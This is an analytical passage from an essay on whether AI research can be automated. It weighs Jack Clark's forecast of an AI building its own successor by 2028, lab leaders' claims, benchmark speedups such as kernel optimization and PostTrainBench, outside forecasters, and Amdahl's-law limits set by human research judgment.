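*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a scenario in which labs get much better at training algorithms, and AI gets much better at improving them, but other abilities lag behind. It also describes how those abilities could catch up. A system that only optimizes benchmarks might find an algorithm that learns from far less data, which would help with almost everything. Discoveries made by optimizing a score are sometimes useful more widely, as Muon was.

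Kapoor and Narayanan would have to concede part of their argument if newer agents started producing papers that the original authors accept, or if a lab showed that changes agents found on scored tasks had made its next model much better at unscored research. New kernel records would not be enough, because Kapoor and Narayanan already expect them.

### Clark and the labs: automated research soon

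In *Automating AI Research* (May 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance at 60% or more that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. He argues, as Anthropic's essay does, that most progress comes from trial and error, and he thinks AI can already do much or all of the engineering this takes. Even fairly uncreative systems could then improve themselves, though more slowly than systems with new ideas. He also thinks further scaling may make models creative enough to replace researchers.

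Other lab leaders have made similar forecasts. Chan, Padarath and colleagues report that Sam Altman of OpenAI expects an automated AI researcher by 2028, and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that one was "a few years away". In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it expects Claude to discover "compute multipliers entirely by itself", according to a transcript by Willison (2026). A compute multiplier of 4 lets a lab train the same model with a quarter of the compute. Anthropic said this in a video promoting its sale of shares, so it had a strong incentive to sound optimistic.

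Most of Clark's evidence comes from scored tasks, such as Anthropic's test of how much a model can speed up a small training program. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't represent a real speedup in training. Clark also cites PostTrainBench, on which the best agents had scored 25% to 28% by April, compared with 51% for models that people at leading labs had trained.

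Clark grants that kernels are unusually easy to verify, and that it isn't clear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, AI can automate. His forecast therefore holds only if success on scored tasks carries over to judgment, or if judgment matters less than researchers think. The rapid gains in choosing experiments shown by TasteVal support his forecast. If agents keep breaking records on scored tasks in 2027 but still can't reproduce a method like SDPO from its paper, or choose projects much better than chance, he would have to push back the date or give up the claim that no people will be involved.

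Forecasters outside the labs were more cautious, though they made their forecasts before the latest models appeared. In a study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (which counts chips and better algorithms) would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. This question differs from Clark's, because a lab could automate its research without tripling its rate of progress, or reach that rate while people still make the decisions.

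Chan and colleagues claim that AI is on track to automate most AI R&D within a few years, and possibly all of it, which is a weaker claim than Clark's. They calculate that once AI R&D is fully automated, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half, if returns to research labor match estimates from past AI progress and nothing else gets in the way. But they concede that there is little data on which tasks will stay hard to automate or how much those tasks will slow everything else.

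### Is automating the engineering enough?

Anthropic takes a third position, arguing that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never gets good research taste, because people would spend most of their time setting directions while Claude did the rest. This argument depends heavily on how much of the work is setting directions, which Anthropic puts at a "single-digit fraction" but which hasn't been measured. Under Amdahl's law, the limit on the speedup is 100 times if that fraction is 1%, 20 times if it is 5%, and 11 times if it is 9%.

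A lab could also use the time it saves to set more directions and check them more carefully. Each researcher would supervise many more projects, so the lab would apply more human judgment in total, even if that judgment were no better. The value of the extra judgment would depend on how many good directions the researchers had left to try.

Some arguments for a large speedup assume much more than automated engineering. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* imagines a company with 200,000 AI researchers, each as good as the best human researcher and 50 times as fast. It argues that if slowing an ordinary lab down by a comparable amount would cripple it, the reverse should help enormously, and it estimates a speedup of around 20 times. This is a good reason to expect a large speedup from full automation, but it doesn't apply to agents that can only carry out other people's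 ideas, because the imagined researchers are as good as the best people at choosing research directions.

Some evidence is awkward for the view that engineering is enough. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, yet even the staff estimate only a fourfold gain in output, which isn't the same as progress in AI. According to the *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, in late November 2026 people still set research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. If agents take over nearly all the engineering and labs still advance only two or three times as fast, then judgment, compute or some other input must have been scarcer than this view assumes. If progress instead speeds up tenfold while people still choose every direction, those who consider research taste the main obstacle will have to concede that labs can progress much faster with the taste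 they already have.
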